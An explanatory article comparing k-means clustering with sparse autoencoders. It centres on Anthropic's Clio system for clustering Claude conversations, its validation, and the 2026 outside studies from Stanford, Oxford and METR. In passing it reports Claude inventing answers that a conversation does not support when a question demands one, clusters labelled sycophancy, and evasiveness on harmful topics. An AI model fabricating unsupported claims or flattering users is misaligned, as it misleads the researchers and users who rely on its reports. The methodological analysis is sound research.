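Clusters are the better choice for an overview of a collection. Each input belongs to one cluster, so the analyst can report that 12% of messages are about refunds, and the shares will add up to 100%. K-means is also much simpler than an SAE and needs much less compute. For embeddings of 768 numbers, 30 centroids contain 23,040 numbers, while an SAE with 16,384 features has about 25 million weights. Pretrained SAEs remove the need for training, but they exist for relatively few models, and their features depend on the texts used to train them.

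SAE results also take longer to read. An SAE has too many features to read one by one, so researchers often cluster the features too. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model describe each of 36,864 features, then embedded the descriptions and arranged them on a map with several levels of detail. Mistakes in the descriptions can carry over to such a map.

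SAEs are more useful for a property that appears across topics or in only a small part of a text. When Jiang and colleagues searched for responses in which a model was stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE features returned one that kept repeating the same words. An analyst can also reuse the same features for a new question, but would have to recompute clusters, which might still group texts by topic.

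An inactive SAE feature is weak evidence that a text lacks the corresponding property. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "animals" may be inactive on a text about dogs because a more specific feature for dogs has taken its place. A plausible description is also weak evidence that the model learned the feature, since SAEs trained on random networks can produce features with plausible descriptions too. If labels for the property already exist, training a simple classifier on them may work better than clustering or an SAE. Budd and colleagues cite a test by Google DeepMind in which SAEs did worse than linear classifiers on a practical task.

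## A large-scale case: Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic clusters people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to get an overview of them. There are millions of conversations, too many for staff to read, and for privacy reasons staff mostly should not read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models do most of the reading and cluster naming. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it.

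### From a conversation to a named cluster

Clio embeds short answers to a question about each conversation, rather than the conversations themselves. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two English sentences, leaving out names. The text model all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, k-means groups the embeddings, and a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each group. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations, of which $45 pays for the answers. Because the embeddings don't come from inside Claude, the clusters are not evidence of how Claude represents requests.

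The question determines which conversations end up close together. Suppose one user curtly asks for a recipe and another curtly asks for a Python script. If the question is about the topic, the first conversation will end up near other recipe requests, but if it is about the user's prompting style, the two will probably end up near each other. Clustering whole conversations would group them by whatever varied most, which is often the topic. Asking a question before the embedding step removes most of the properties the question isn't about. It also removes two common confounders, conversation length and language, because all the answers are short and in English.

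However, later steps cannot recover anything the answer leaves out. One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the summary mentions only the broader topic of "digital marketing".

Tamkin and colleagues set k according to the size of the dataset, and it can reach many thousands. They keep the exact values secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse could occur without forming its own cluster. They see the data as "a continuous manifold of conversation types" and k-means as a good way to find neighbourhoods in it, rather than natural groups. On this view, k determines how finely Clio divides a continuum, so there is no single correct value.

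To name a cluster, Clio gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to the cluster's centroid. The model must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the members from the non-members. The name should be specific, such as "Assist with high school math homework" instead of "Help with homework". Random members and nearby non-members are a good mix of examples, but the prompt does not allow the model to answer that the members have nothing in common, and Clio does not routinely test each name on further summaries.

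Nobody can read thousands of names, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy:

1. Embed the name and description of every cluster, and use k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each.
2. Have Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, then merge duplicates across neighbourhoods.
3. Have Claude assign every cluster to the category that fits it best.
4. Rename each category to suit the clusters it received.

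Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough. With $L$ levels, the target number of categories shrinks by the same factor each time:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Going from 1,000 clusters to 10 top categories in three levels gives a factor of 1/10, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Cluster names become vaguer at each higher level. One WildChat user asked how to reduce GPU usage when training a language model. The question's lowest-level cluster was about technical guidance on developing language models, but its top-level category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That category also included a philosophical question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

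### What Anthropic used the clusters for

In a sample of one million conversations from October 2024, the largest top-level category was web and mobile application development, with over 10% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also measured how overrepresented each language was in each cluster. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. The researchers warn that another cluster with much the same content could have a different mix of languages, so a language overrepresented in one cluster may not be overrepresented in the topic as a whole.

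The analysis was most convincing when used to find abuse. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Staff used the cluster only to decide where to look, so inexact boundaries mattered little. Anthropic does not take automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

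Anthropic also used the clusters to find errors in its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Staff looked for clusters that the classifiers flagged often but Claude rated as harmless. One contained conversations about the combat statistics of characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

A missing cluster is much weaker evidence than a present one. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or users, except in safety investigations, and k-means may never give a rare behaviour its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

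### What the validation tested

Tamkin and colleagues checked individual steps by hand. They compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

They also reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. A typical error would be a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

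So about 97% of a cluster's members fit its name, which is very good. But the review did not measure how many conversations in other clusters also fit that name. There could be many when thousands of clusters divide a continuum. For example, if three clusters of equal size all consist of requests to debug Python code, the name "debugging Python code" would fit every member of each cluster, but each would contain at most a third of such requests. Using the size of one cluster as the total would undercount them by at least a factor of three.

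To test the steps together, Tamkin and colleagues made artificial conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 categories, such as financial planning and investment, and had Claude divide them into narrower topics and write conversations on each. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them as usual, then assigned each cluster to the best match among the 20 original categories instead of generating its own top categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

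A second test used 19,488 conversations in 18 harmful or unethical categories, and accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness probably explains part of the drop, since it affected both the summaries and the quality of the artificial conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Because Clio received the true categories, these tests show that it can assign conversations to known categories, not that it can discover them. High scores also become easier to reach as k rises, for the same reason that high purity does. With one conversation per cluster, the tests would measure only how well Claude sorts summaries into 20 categories. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since Claude wrote each artificial one to fit a single narrow topic.

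Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the same data without supplying the categories. Most questions about software went into one category for software development, and most of those about health and fitness went into another. Most book discussions were split between a category for literature and one for politics, culture and society. A large share of the questions about geopolitics went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a result that Tamkin and colleagues call valid but suboptimal. They judged this run qualitatively. They could also have measured how well Clio discovers categories by computing the adjusted Rand index between its categories and the true ones, and reported that score alongside the 94%.

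### The interpretation guidance of 2026

Anthropic later published guidance for the outside researchers in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The guidance is more cautious than the 2024 paper, partly because researchers had begun to ask about more than topics.

Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. For example, if asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. Enough answers like this would form a cluster with a clear name and no basis in fact. Similarly, if the question asks what Claude did wrong, even a faultless conversation will end up in a cluster that describes a problem. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable",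 or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

Names also tend to overstate harm. The prompts for the higher levels of the hierarchy include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy". In the 2024 review, however, when the names of clusters flagged as harmful were faulty, they were usually too generic about the type of harm. Both findings may well be right, because instructions that help make names specific for harmful conversations can also make them alarming for ordinary ones.

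The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. Anthropic says nobody should cite them for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 paper did not validate. The 3% error rate therefore does not indicate how many conversations in a "sycophancy" cluster contain any sycophancy.

The sizes of clusters are unreliable for several reasons:

- Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters.
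- Several small topics may share a cluster, and Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to release.
- Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026.
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

The differences between runs come partly from the summaries, because a language model can word its answer differently each time. Repeating k-means on stored embeddings would miss this variation, so testing stability properly requires regenerating the summaries too.

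### Classifiers for counting, clusters for description

Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with categorical classifiers, in which Claude sorts conversations into categories the researcher defined in advance. Open-ended clusters can then show what each category contains. To study medical advice, for example, a researcher would count the conversations that Claude classifies as asking for it, then cluster them to see what people ask about.

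This is a sound division of labour, since the categories stay the same from one run to the next. But a classifier's count can also be badly wrong, especially for something rare. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of conversations has some property, and that the classifier detects a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The share it reports is

$$q=\pi t+(1-\pi)f$$

If $\pi$ is 1%, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 2%, the classifier reports 2.9%, nearly three times the true share. A researcher who knows $t$ and $f$ can correct for this:

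$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Estimating $t$ and $f$ requires people to label a sample of real conversations. This is practical for a fixed category but less so for a cluster, which may not exist in the next run. Even for a fixed category, labeling requires access to the conversations, which outside researchers did not have.

### How outside researchers used the results

The three groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models. Each wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received the categories' names, descriptions and counts but never saw these conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the texts. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat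 has more casual and creative use.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study, mostly used fixed categories for counting and open-ended clusters for description. In 72% of conversations, Claude judged that the user led and the AI assisted. When asked a yes/no question about friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, it found some in 49.7%. For only those conversations, it then answered open-ended questions about what caused the friction and how the user responded, and it could still answer that there was none.

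Even with fixed categories, a percentage depends on which conversations are counted. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of tasks were consequential or high-stakes, meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. This figure excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Anthropic's summary of the study omits this exclusion and gives the figure as over half of Claude conversations.

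Some of the Stanford results do rely on cluster sizes. Shao and colleagues read the descriptions of the clusters of user responses and labelled each cluster as active, such as correcting Claude, or passive, such as dropping the subject. By this count, users responded actively in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Combining many clusters is safer than comparing two, because the total does not change if a conversation moves from one active cluster to another. But every conversation in a cluster gets the same label. For example, the cluster for restarting a conversation also included users who reworded their request or corrected the output. The 78.7% is therefore less certain than the 49.7%, which came from a single yes/no question.

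The evidence that Claude answered the questions correctly is limited. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations themselves and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%. That figure is too high because they used the same conversations to reword the questions and to measure agreement. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%.

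They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the $K$ categories by normalized entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{H}{\log K}$$

This measure is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Four of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so they separated conversations into different categories. The measure does not show whether the answers were right, since random answers would score close to 1. Shao and colleagues say they could not check any labels against the Claude conversations and expect a small number to be wrong.

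The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Claude judged both sides of each conversation, so its overall impression could have created part of the link. The published accuracy figures don't cover either kind of judgement. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford questions from the results because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading cluster descriptions.

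METR is studying how much time coding agents save, which requires numbers more than clusters. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares this with the time the task actually took. The early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But estimates can correlate perfectly with the true times and still all be twice as long, which would double the apparent speed-up. Such a constant error would matter less when comparing two models, because it would affect both equally. An earlier METR analysis, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), used transcripts from seven of its own staff and had only 34 known times for checking the estimates.
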